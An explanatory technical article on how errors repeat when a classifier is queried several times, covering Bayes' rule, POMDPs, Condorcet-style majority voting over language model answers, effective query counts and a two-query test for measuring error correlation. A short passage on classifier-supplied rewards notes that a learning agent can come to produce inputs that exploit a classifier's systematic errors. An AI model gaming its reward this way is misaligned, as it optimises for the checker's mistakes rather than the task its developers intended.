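# Correlated errors in repeated classifier queries, and their consequences for planning and learning agents

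## Classifiers, repeated queries and the independence assumption

A classifier is any model, sensor or rule that answers a question about the world with a label or a probability. Robots use classifiers to tell open doors from closed ones, self-driving cars use them to read traffic lights, and software agents use them to check whether a task is finished. Because any answer may be wrong, an agent often repeats its request, or query, in the hope that the mistakes will cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out if a mistake on one query makes the same mistake more likely on the next, and the classifier's accuracy does not show whether this happens.

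A robot has to get through a doorway, which is equally likely to be clear or blocked. Its classifier looks at a camera image and returns "clear" or "blocked", and is right 90% of the time in either case. The robot makes three queries and gets "clear" each time. If the classifier's errors are independent, the odds that the doorway is clear are now 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. But if the classifier is a fixed program and all three queries use the same photograph, the second and third answers must repeat the first, and the probability is still 90%. The robot sees the same three answers in both cases. If it assumes independence when it has reused one photograph, it will expect the doorway to be blocked after three "clear" answers about once in 730 times, when the actual rate is one in ten.

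### Error rates, odds and belief

The robot's question is "is the doorway clear?", so "clear" counts as a yes. A false positive is a yes when the truth is no, and its rate, a, is the share of blocked doorways that the classifier labels "clear". A false negative is a no when the truth is yes, and its rate, b, is the share of clear doorways that the classifier labels "blocked". Here both rates are 0.1. False positives are much more harmful, because they send the robot into an obstacle, while false negatives send it on a detour.

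Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an answer should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false (90% is 9 to 1):

odds after the answer = odds before × (probability of that answer if the statement is true ÷ probability of that answer if it is false)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It equals (1 − b)/a for a yes and b/(1 − a) for a no, so in the doorway case a "clear" multiplies the odds by 9 and a "blocked" divides them by 9. Three independent "clear" answers multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. When all three answers come from a single photograph, the run has probability 0.9 if the doorway is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked, so it multiplies the odds by only 9. Bayes' rule is correct in both cases, and any mistake by the designer lies in the probabilities that go into it.

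When the two error rates differ, a yes and a no shift the odds by different amounts. In an example from Thrun, Burgard and Fox's textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), a robot's camera reports an open door as open 60% of the time and a closed door as open 20% of the time. If "open" counts as yes, then b = 0.4 and a = 0.2. An "open" reading triples the odds that the door is open, while a "closed" reading halves them. Starting from even odds, one "open" reading raises the probability to 75%. The robot then pushes the door, which would open a closed door 80% of the time, and the probability rises to 95%. A second "open" reading raises it to 98.3%. *Probabilistic Robotics* warns against treating this as certainty, giving the example of an aircraft on autopilot with a 0.983 chance of not crashing. The 98.3% also assumes that the camera's errors on the two readings are independent, given the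 door's state at each reading.

An agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world. For the doorway this is one number, and for a robot lost in a building it is a probability for every place the robot might be.

### Conditional independence

The premise has an exact form. Write x for the truth and z₁ and z₂ for two answers. The answers are conditionally independent given x if, for every value of x and every pair of answers,

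P(z₁, z₂ | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x)

or, equivalently, P(z₂ | x, z₁) = P(z₂ | x). Once the truth is known, the first answer tells nothing further about the second. For a longer run of answers the probability of the entire run has to split into a product in this way, and checking the answers two at a time does not guarantee that it will.

Even when a useful classifier's errors are independent, its answers about the same fact are correlated, because they all depend on that fact. In the doorway case with independent errors, two answers match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a first "clear" raises the chance of a second from 50% to 82%. Among blocked doorways alone, this correlation disappears, and a second false "clear" occurs 10% of the time whatever the first answer was. When all three answers come from one photograph, the correlation remains even among blocked doorways, because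 a false "clear" is repeated in the other two answers. For this classifier, 82% agreement between pairs of answers is therefore no cause for alarm, but 100% agreement would be.

Whether a classifier's outputs are independent "once the truth is known" also depends on how much of the truth is included. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) worked with a robot that looks for doors and signs in buildings. They argue that its detector's outputs are independent given both the object and its surroundings, but not given the object alone, because the surroundings affect every image. The detector may respond differently to a reflective glass door than to a solid oak one, and this difference will persist as long as the robot faces that door. They expect a robot that stands still in front of a static scene to gain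 no new information after a handful of images.

### Persistent and transient errors

A transient error arises independently at each query. Electronic noise in a sensor produces such errors, and so does random sampling. For example, a language model that picks its output words partly by chance can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A persistent error recurs whenever the classifier receives the same input or a very similar one. Glare on a lens can cause one, as can an object of unusual shape or a gap in the training data that leaves the classifier with no good basis for an answer. The extreme case is a deterministic program, which repeats any error exactly when it receives the same input again.

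Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use this distinction in *The missing link*, in a safety argument about automated driving. Their example is a car that is waiting to turn left and has to judge an oncoming vehicle's speed from a series of camera frames. If the car misplaces the vehicle in several consecutive frames, it can misjudge the speed and turn into the vehicle's path. When rain or snow causes the errors, Salay and colleagues treat each one as an independent event, so a long run of them is improbable. If the cause is the way the vehicle's surface reflects light, the error continues in every frame. A test that scores frames one at a time could give the same error rate in both cases.

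Other ordinary causes of lasting errors include large vehicles that hide small ones, sensor blind spots, and dark surfaces that return little signal to laser scanners. All three appear in *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for testing self-driving cars in simulation. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle that its sensors sometimes fail to detect. Collisions became rarer as the share of time with a successful detection rose to about 75%, but further gains made no difference. The length of the unbroken gaps in detection had a much larger effect. This result comes from one simulated scenario, but it makes sense because a car can drive safely through many brief lapses in detection but not through one long one.

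Whether an error persists depends on its cause and on what changes between queries. Falling snow changes from frame to frame, but snow that has settled on a traffic light obscures it in every image until someone clears it. Glare persists while a robot is parked but may disappear when the robot moves a metre. Many errors recur on some repeated queries but not on others, and the part that recurs limits accuracy no matter how many queries are made.

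An exercise in *Probabilistic Robotics* shows that repetition can sometimes reveal a persistent fault. A distance sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty sensor always reads below one metre. True distances are uniformly distributed between zero and three metres, so a working sensor reads below one metre a third of the time. Each short reading therefore triples the odds of a fault, which start at 1 to 99. After five short readings in a row, each of a new distance, the probability of a fault is 71%. This calculation works only because the inputs differ. If all five readings were of the same wall, a working sensor less than a metre away would also give five short readings.

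### Agents that act on what they cannot see directly

A robot at a doorway has to act on its belief, and the usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the agent cannot see. When the agent chooses an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a numerical reward and an observation, such as a classifier's answer, with probabilities that depend on the new state and the action. Its aim is the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that a policy needs only the current belief, because a properly computed belief already contains all the information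 about the state that past actions and observations provide. They also treat gathering information as an action like any other, so a further query is worth making when the information justifies the delay.

Their best-known example has an agent in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Bayes' rule then gives odds of about 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%, that the tiger is on that side, and opening the other door gains 6.7 points on average. Now suppose an echo in the room fixes the side the growl seems to come from, so a second listen always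 repeats the first. An agent following the same policy would still open a door after two matching growls, but the true probability would be 85%, and opening would lose 6.5 points on average.

Planning of this kind starts from a model of how actions change the world and how often observations are misleading. Reinforcement learning does not need that model in advance. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to more reward; the standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A learning agent with a partial view of the world still needs some memory or belief to act well, and classifiers often supply it. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose tasks refer to events, such as collecting a package or running a red light, and which have only a fallible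 model to detect those events. They warn that the model's errors are correlated across repeated queries, and that ignoring this can lead to dangerous behaviour.

### Why designers assume independence anyway

The independence assumption is attractive mainly because it simplifies the arithmetic. A full description of ten yes-or-no answers needs the probability of every possible run of ten, which takes 1,023 separate numbers for clear doorways and as many again for blocked ones. Conditional independence reduces these to two, a and b. IIT Delhi's *State Estimation I* shows that the belief after any number of measurements is then the starting belief times one factor per measurement, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The agent can therefore process each new answer with a single multiplication and then discard it. Thrun, Burgard and Fox call conditional independence the primary reason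 why many of the algorithms in their book are computationally tractable.

Standard planning models also build in the independence assumption. In a POMDP, the probability of an observation depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot also depend on what the classifier returned last time. A designer can get around this by including the cause of the error in the state, so that the agent holds beliefs about whether there is glare, for example. This only works for causes that somebody has thought of. Velez and colleagues decided against modelling every cause for their door-finding robot, because a model of the surroundings detailed enough to account for every image would be intractable.

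Recent planners keep the assumption. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) multiply an image classifier's output directly into the planner's belief. In a simulated crossing, where a car must identify the colour of a traffic light from photographs, this scored −3.57. A version that knew the true colour scored −3.32, and one that ignored the camera scored −15.4. The multiplication therefore does very well under the model's conditions, where each new image depends only on the current state, so misreading the light at one step doesn't make a misreading at the next more likely. A real car waiting at a light, however, sees nearly the same picture repeatedly. Schäfers and colleagues offer ways to discount images when the classifier is unsure. But when they added noise to the traffic-light images, the classifier was often both wrong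 and highly confident, and checks on its uncertainty cannot catch such errors.

Practitioners have some grounds for tolerating the assumption. Thrun, Burgard and Fox report that Bayes filters, which apply Bayes' rule repeatedly as the world changes, are "surprisingly robust" when the assumption fails, and they advise choosing the state so that whatever it omits has close to random effects. But this rule of thumb comes from robots that mostly drive around and so keep changing their view, which gives little reason to expect the same robustness from an agent that queries one photograph three times. A robotics course at the University of Washington still presents conditional independence as the working assumption for laser sensors, alongside a warning that overconfidence "can be catastrophic" for a Bayes filter.

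### Four uses of a classifier

The harm from a repeated error depends on how the agent uses the classifier's answers. The doorway robot uses them to estimate a single fact that doesn't change between queries, and it risks forming a much stronger belief than the evidence supports.

An agent may instead be tracking events, such as whether it has picked up the package yet or run a red light along the way. One false positive can be enough for it to conclude that the job is done, and every further query is another chance for one. In Li and colleagues' work, for example, a mining robot digs repeatedly in one spot and becomes increasingly confident that it has found gold.

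A third use is search. The agent generates many candidate plans, programs or routes, submits each to a verifier (a classifier that labels an answer, plan or action as acceptable or not), and stops at the first one that passes. Each query concerns a different item, but a verifier that misses one type of flaw will miss it in every candidate that has it, and a longer search is more likely to reach such a candidate.

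Finally, a classifier can supply the rewards from which an agent learns. Training then makes behavior that received a "yes" more frequent, whether or not the "yes" was correct. If the classifier's errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on some property of the input, the agent can learn to produce inputs with that property.

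## Calculating what repeated answers are worth

The doorway robot's case is the easiest to calculate because the fact it asks about doesn't change. If the robot makes an odd number of queries and takes the majority answer, the benefit depends on how the classifier's errors are distributed across images.

### Majority votes when errors are independent

If three independent answers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong. A particular two are wrong and the other right with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and there are three such pairs, which makes 0.027. All three are wrong with probability 0.001. A majority vote of three answers is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. With five answers the error rate is 0.86%, and with eleven it is about 0.03%.

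In general, if each answer is right with probability q and the number of answers n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. For three votes this comes to 3q² − 2q³. Even numbers are a waste of a query. If a coin toss settles ties, two votes are exactly as accurate as one, and four as three.

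The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic theorem about such votes in 1785. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then larger groups are right more often, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. The reason becomes clear when two more votes join an odd number n. They can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers oppose it. Counting those cases gives the change in accuracy:

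C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2q − 1)

Going from one vote to three at q = 0.9 adds 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072, which raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%. The final factor, 2q − 1, is negative when q is below one half, so every extra pair of votes then lowers accuracy. At q = 0.4, majority voting is right 35% of the time with three votes and 25% with eleven.

Few people now accept the theorem's conclusion that accuracy becomes near-perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it "untenable" because the theorem's two premises conflict. The premises are that voters err independently and that each voter is right more often than wrong. Voters who see the same evidence in the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are independent only when the analyst holds all of those shared circumstances constant. But some circumstances are misleading,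 and in those the voters are wrong more often than right, which violates the second premise. For repeated queries to one classifier, the most important shared circumstance is the input.

### Giving each item its own chance of a correct answer

The usual repair is to let q, the probability that the classifier answers correctly, vary from item to item (for the robot, from photograph to photograph). Given an item's q, the answers are independent. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) applies this model to yes-or-no questions that a language model answers several times. Accuracy on a single query is the average of q over all items, and the accuracy of a majority vote is the average of the majority formula over all items.

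Both extreme cases from the doorway example can be described with q. If q is 0.9 for every photograph, errors are independent and Condorcet's arithmetic applies. If q is 1 for 90% of photographs and 0 for the other 10%, the classifier behaves like a fixed program, and a majority vote over a thousand answers is only as accurate as a single answer.

As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on whichever answer is more likely for that item. Items with q above one half end up almost always right, and items below one half almost always wrong. Accuracy therefore approaches

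share of items with q above ½, plus half the share with q exactly ½

and this is a ceiling that no number of queries can raise. (It need not be the best accuracy along the way, as will become clear.) The same limit holds for juries. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, considered jurors who differ only in how they interpret one shared body of evidence. They proved that the majority's accuracy tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Their example is a hair that the wind carries from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. More jurors would bring the verdict closer to the best possible reading of that hair, which is still the wrong verdict. One photograph of a doorway plays the same part for a classifier.

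Now suppose the doorway classifier is partly random, so it can give different answers for the same photograph. It is always wrong on 6% of the photographs of clear doorways and 6% of those of blocked doorways. On the other 94% of each kind, it is wrong 4.26% of the time, independently at each query. Its overall error rate is still 10% (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0426).

Taking a majority of three votes cuts the transient error on the 94% of ordinary photographs from 4.26% to 0.53%, which contributes 0.5 percentage points to the total. Voting doesn't reduce the error on the other 6%, so the overall error rate is 6.5%, instead of the 2.8% expected if errors were independent. Five votes lower it to 6.1% and eleven to 6.0%, so most of the benefit comes from the second and third queries. The designer who expected an error rate of 0.03% from eleven votes is wrong by a factor of about 200.

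A rare persistent error matters most when a designer relies on repetition for extreme reliability. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from cryptography, where programs often need to check that a large number is prime. The Rabin–Miller test accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds accept it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Cryptographers ask for a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, which takes 64 rounds. But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program in memory and make it accept every non-prime. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month without a restart. The false acceptance rate cannot fall below that figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. On these figures, the rounds after about the twenty-first add almost no reliability. Further rounds would run on the same faulty program,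 so the remedy is error-correcting memory.

### When extra votes reduce accuracy

The 6% of bad photographs in the doorway case had q = 0, so voting could not lower accuracy on them. Voting lowers accuracy on items with q between zero and one half, and a classifier can have enough of these for the loss to exceed the gain on other items.

In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), Liu analyses how gains and losses combine. Voting changes accuracy slowly on items with q close to one half, because q(1 − q) is largest there and its powers shrink least as votes accumulate. Items further from one half change early and then level off. Overall accuracy can therefore rise at first, as items with q well above one half improve, and fall later, as items with q slightly below one half get worse. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of items have q = 0.8 and 40% have q = 0.3. A single query is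 right 60% of the time, three votes 62.4% and five votes 63.0%. Accuracy then declines back towards 60% as more votes are added. Liu also shows that, for some populations of items, accuracy changes direction infinitely often, although the changes become tiny. A rise in accuracy between one vote and five is therefore weak evidence about accuracy at fifty.

Such reversals also occur outside constructed examples. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, answered multiple-choice physics questions. Its accuracy under voting rose and then fell as the number of calls increased.

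Liu tested voting with small open language models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. A model's "temperature" setting controls how random its answers are. Raising it from 0.2 to 2.0 for Llama 3.1-8B on the duplicates task made single answers less accurate but increased the gain from five votes from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points, because more of the model's errors became transient and voting removes transient errors. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2 on single answers, but 1.04 points more accurate after five votes. A designer who plans to use voting should therefore compare classifiers on voted accuracy.

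Averaged over all items, three votes can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the rate at which pairs of answers disagree. This is because the change in an item's accuracy is q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is never larger in size than q(1 − q), and two queries about that item disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). In one of Liu's settings, pairs of answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 disagreed on about 0.6% of questions, so three votes could add at most about 0.3 points. For the doorway classifier, pairs disagree 7.7% of the time, so the bound is 3.8 points, and the actual gain is 3.5.

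### The effective number of queries

It is convenient to have one number for how strongly errors repeat. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between being right on one query and being right on another query about the same item. Write p for average accuracy, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has variance p(1 − p). Two answers about an item with success probability q are both right with probability q², so the covariance between their scores, taken over all items, is the average of q² minus p². This is just the variance of q, and so

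ρ = variance of q ÷ [p(1 − p)]

ρ is 0 if q is the same for every item and 1 if every q is 0 or 1. For the doorway classifier, the average of q² is 0.94 × 0.9574² = 0.8617. Subtracting 0.9² leaves 0.0517, and dividing by 0.09 gives ρ ≈ 0.57. After this classifier makes an error, its next answer about the same photograph is wrong 62% of the time instead of 10%.

Next, take the average score over n queries about one item. Its variance has n terms of size p(1 − p), one for each answer, and n(n − 1) covariance terms of size ρp(1 − p), all divided by n². This simplifies to

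p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With m independent queries the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of queries:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.57, three queries about one photograph are worth 1.4 independent ones, eleven are worth 1.6, and the limit is 1.74. Testing this classifier with eleven queries on each of 100 photographs takes 1,100 queries, but measures its accuracy only as precisely as single queries on 163 separate photographs would.

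Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of limit in a different problem. Their sources give numerical estimates, such as several sensors' estimates of the distance to a wall, and the errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities at once). A group of positively dependent sources is then equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cover the case in which every pair of sources is equally correlated, where the formula above applies with the correlation between sources in place of ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of sources is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters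 Do You Really Have*, describe what another correlated expert adds to the existing ones as "usually very little".

The formula assumes that every pair of answers is equally correlated. This is reasonable for repeated queries about one unchanged photograph, where nothing distinguishes the second query from the tenth, but less so for a video, where neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do. The error from this assumption can be small. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine different language models and gets 2.18 effective votes, while a method based on the full pattern of correlations gives 2.16.

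A more serious limitation is that the formula describes the variance of an average score and does not determine how often the majority is right. Another classifier might always be right on 84% of photographs and be wrong 62% of the time on the remaining 16%. Its accuracy would also be 90% and its ρ would also be 0.57, so its effective number of queries would be the same at every n. But on the remaining 16% of photographs q = 0.38, so voting would make its answers less accurate.

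| Votes | Error if all errors are independent | Error if 6% of photographs are always wrong | Error if 16% of photographs are wrong 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 12.8% |
| Limit | 0% | 6% | 16.2% |

The two correlated classifiers in the table are the best and worst possible cases for three votes. Liu's formulas show that any classifier with this accuracy and this ρ has a three-vote error between 6.5% and 10.9%. With unlimited votes, the range widens to between 2.3% and 17.7%. Where the error falls within these ranges depends on the shape of the distribution of q. A common choice is a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of smooth curves between 0 and 1. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives a closed formula for the three-vote error under this distribution, which is 9.2%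 at the doorway classifier's accuracy and ρ. Voting therefore helps much less when difficulty is spread smoothly than the 6% example suggests. Three votes are certain to help only if ρ is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.44 at 90% accuracy.

The effective number is also a poor guide to belief. For the classifier that is always wrong on 6% of photographs, eleven "clear" answers give a probability of 90.7% that the doorway is clear, which is lower than after two. Treating the eleven answers as 1.63 independent ones, and so multiplying the odds by 9 to the power 1.63, would give 97.3%.

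### Unanimous answers can lower confidence

To see where that figure comes from, suppose the robot starts from even odds and gets a run of n "clear" answers on one photograph. If the doorway is clear, only an ordinary photograph can produce this run, and the probability is 0.94 × 0.9574ⁿ. If the doorway is blocked, a persistently misleading photograph always produces the run and an ordinary one very rarely does, so the total probability is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0426ⁿ. Because the starting odds are even, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the doorway is clear as the first probability divided by the second.

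After one "clear" answer, the probability that the doorway is clear is 90%. It peaks at 93.3% after two, then falls to 93.2% after three, 91.0% after ten, and about 54% after sixty.

The second answer helps because it nearly rules out a transient error. After that, the main rival explanation is a persistent error, and further agreement favours it, because a misleading photograph gives the same answer every time, while an ordinary photograph of a clear doorway gives a false "blocked" 4.26% of the time. Sixty queries of an ordinary photograph should include two or three false answers, and the chance of none is about 7%. In this model, any disagreement proves that the photograph is not persistently misleading, so two "clear" answers and one "blocked" give a higher probability that the doorway is clear (95.7%) than three "clear" answers do.

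Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in several settings. They imagine a laboratory test that decides whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy and is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, contamination makes the result "Britain" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence in a British origin starts at 50%, peaks at about 95% after five unanimous "Britain" results, falls to about 62% after twenty, and eventually returns to 50%. In their model of a police line-up, which uses error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses, a biased line-up leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, unanimous witnesses can never bring the probability of guilt to 95%, and it begins to fall after the third witness. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

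Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, which acquitted a defendant whom all of its judges condemned. Using estimated error rates for modern juries and assuming a small chance of biased proceedings, they find that the probability of guilt falls as 23 judges approach unanimity. They concede that their curves are unlikely to be exactly right, because real judges confer. More generally, they advise that a system which acts when agreement passes a lower threshold may also need an upper one.

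Clemen and Winkler's normal model cannot produce this fall in confidence, because the precision of its combined estimate depends on the number of sources and their correlations, but not on whether the readings agree. The fall requires an unobserved condition, such as a bad photograph, that the pattern of answers can reveal.

A blog post in reply, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called most of the conclusions reasonable "if a bit exaggerated". It rejected a news report's claim about the line-up result, that more unanimous witnesses could leave the verdict no better than a guess, and suggested that an independence assumption was responsible. The suggestion is justified, because the line-up model assumes that witnesses at a fair line-up err independently, which makes a long unanimous run almost impossible unless something has gone wrong. If some culprits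 have faces that everybody remembers, fair line-ups will produce unanimous witnesses too, and unanimity is no longer suspicious.

The same is true of classifiers. If some photographs are so easy that the classifier is always right, a long unanimous run may come from one of those. With even starting odds, confidence then tends to

share always right ÷ (share always right + share always wrong)

If 6% of photographs are still always wrong and the overall error is still 10%, but half of all photographs are always right, confidence peaks at 93.2% after three answers and then falls only to 89.3%. If 84% are always right and the remaining 10% are wrong 40% of the time, confidence rises to about 93.3% and stays there, so the decline practically disappears. For a deterministic program, as before, confidence stays at 90%.

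The outcome also depends on how informative a faulty classifier's answers are. Gunn and colleagues' contaminated test carries no information about where the pot was made, so confidence returns to its starting point. If the contaminated test were still slightly informative, confidence would dip and then climb towards certainty, because many results from even a poor test add up to strong evidence. In the doorway model, the bad photographs always give the wrong answer, so a "clear" from one of them is evidence that the doorway is blocked. By the sixty-fourth "clear", the robot should think the doorway is more likely blocked than clear, and by the hundredth, the probability that it is clear is 17%.

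A designer should build that last behaviour into a robot only with good evidence that the classifier has almost no easy inputs, and many classifiers have plenty. In Liu's setting where Qwen disagreed with itself on only 0.6% of questions, the model must have been almost always right or almost always wrong on nearly every question. A long unanimous run from such a classifier is likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so it justifies barely more confidence than the first answer did.

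## Measuring how far errors repeat

The doorway calculations assumed that the designer knew how often photographs mislead the classifier. Nobody knows this rate in advance, and it can't be calculated from an accuracy score. To measure it, the designer needs a set of items with known true answers and must query the classifier at least twice on each.

### What counts as a repeat

A classifier has a different ρ for each way of repeating a query. An agent might resubmit the same photograph, use the next video frame, drive a metre and take a new picture, or reword its question to a language model. An error that recurs with one of these methods may not recur with another, so the test has to repeat queries the same way the agent will.

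*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Language models were given a contract and a statement about it, and asked whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. On 30 such items, the study compared twelve identical requests with twelve requests in four versions, which differed in how many other statements the model saw and had to label. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to all twelve identical requests on every item, and five of the 30 answers were wrong, so ρ in this sample was exactly 1. With varied requests, its answers were unanimous on 27 items. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were unanimous on 29 items with identical requests and on 23 with varied ones. Accuracy hardly changed for either model. Thirty items are too few to estimate these differences precisely, but a designer who measured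 ρ with identical requests would have the wrong number for an agent that varies them.

A test on video should use the same interval between frames as the agent does. The calculations below do not cover a language model that can see its previous answer in the conversation, because it isn't answering afresh.

### The two-query test

The designer draws items at random from the situations the agent will face, queries each one twice, and counts three outcomes: both answers right, one right (a split), and both wrong. Then

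p = share both right + half the share split

ρ = 1 − share split ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

The quantity in square brackets is the expected share of splits if errors were independent and every item were equally hard, so ρ measures how far the actual share falls below it.

For the doorway classifier that is always wrong on 6% of photographs, 1,000 photographs should give about 862 with both answers right, 77 with one right and one wrong, and 62 with both wrong (the counts sum to 1,001 because of rounding). Independent errors at the same accuracy would give 810, 180 and 10. The persistent error makes double errors about six times as common, and the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.57.

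With 1,000 items, the standard error of this ρ is about 0.04, which puts ρ between roughly 0.49 and 0.66. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.14 and the estimate is close to useless. Precision depends on the number of errors in the sample, so a classifier that is wrong once in a thousand queries needs a far larger test.

Errors on clear and blocked doorways should be counted separately. Suppose a classifier's errors are independent given the doorway's true state, but it mislabels 20% of blocked doorways and no clear ones. Pooling equal numbers of each gives ρ = 0.11, purely because blocked doorways are harder to classify. A pooled count also mixes repeated false "clear" answers, whose frequency the agent needs, with false "blocked" answers, which are much less harmful.

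### From two queries to any number of votes

Liu proves that the results of two queries per item bound the accuracy of an eleven-vote majority. The accuracy of a vote on one item depends only on q, the probability that a single query classifies that item correctly. Two queries per item are enough to estimate the average of q, which is p, and the average of q², which is s, the share of items with both answers right. These two averages determine the average of any quadratic in q.

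If a quadratic lies on or above the vote's accuracy curve for every q between 0 and 1, its average over the items is at least the vote's overall accuracy. The lowest such average is therefore the tightest upper limit this method gives. Similarly, the highest average of a quadratic on or below the curve gives the lower limit. No tighter limits are possible from p and s alone because, for each limit, some population of items with the same p and s and at most three different values of q reaches it.

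For three votes the limits have a closed form. The accuracy on one item is 3q² − 2q³, so the only unknown is the average of q³. Whatever number c is, q(q − c)² is never negative, and neither is its average. Setting c = s/p shows that the average of q³ is at least s²/p. The same argument applied to (1 − q)(q − c)², with c = (p − s)/(1 − p), shows that it is at most s − (p − s)²/(1 − p). Three-vote accuracy therefore lies between

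s + 2(p − s)² ÷ (1 − p) and 3s − 2s² ÷ p

For the doorway classifier these come to 89.1% and 93.5%, the same range as before, so three votes may help but are not guaranteed to. The two correlated classifiers in the earlier table are at opposite ends of this range. They produce the same three counts on average, so no amount of two-query testing can distinguish them.

In terms of counts, the earlier upper limit on ρ for a guaranteed gain means that splits must be more than twice as common as double errors. Equivalently, after a wrong answer, the next answer must be more likely right than wrong. The doorway classifier has 77 splits but would need more than 124. At 90% accuracy, a guaranteed gain would require more than 100 splits, and so fewer than 50 double errors, per 1,000 items.

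Whether to make more queries then depends on two comparisons. Three votes can raise accuracy by at most half the share of splits, so if that gain would be too small, the designer can stop there. If splits exceed twice the double errors, three votes will help. The doorway classifier meets neither condition, so the designer needs more data. With a third query on each of the 1,000 photographs, the designer could measure the actual gain of 3.5 points to within about 0.7 points.

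### Tests on language models

Liu tried the method on the same two tasks as before, QQP (duplicate questions) and QNLI (sentences that may answer a question). Three small open models answered 8,192 examples from each task five times at each of three temperatures. Liu calculated the bounds from the first two answers to each example. In all 18 settings, the observed accuracy of three and five votes fell within the bounds, allowing for sampling error. This is a weak check because the votes reused the answers used to calculate the bounds.

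Liu fixed two further settings in advance and ran each on 6,144 fresh draws, which gave better evidence. In both, splits were more than twice as common as double errors, and a third query on 1,024 of the draws confirmed a gain. The table gives counts per 1,000 items and changes in percentage points.

| Setting | Both right | Split | Both wrong | ρ | Change three votes could make | Change measured |
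|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway classifier | 862 | 77 | 62 | 0.57 | −0.9 to +3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, long questions, temperature 2.0 | 467 | 376 | 157 | 0.17 | +1.7 to +8.0 | +3.22 |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI, reworded prompts, temperature 2.0 | 597 | 288 | 115 | 0.25 | +1.6 to +8.8 | +4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI, fixed prompt, temperature 0.2 | 839 | 6 | 155 | 0.98 | −0.3 to +0.3 | +0.01 |

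Allowing for sampling error reduces the guaranteed gains for Llama and Phi to about 0.7 points each. These gains are relative to each setting's own starting accuracy. Phi with reworded prompts reached 81.15% after three votes, but Phi with one fixed prompt scored 84.28% on the same examples with a single query. Rewording made the errors less persistent largely by adding new ones, so the designer would have done better to query the fixed prompt once.

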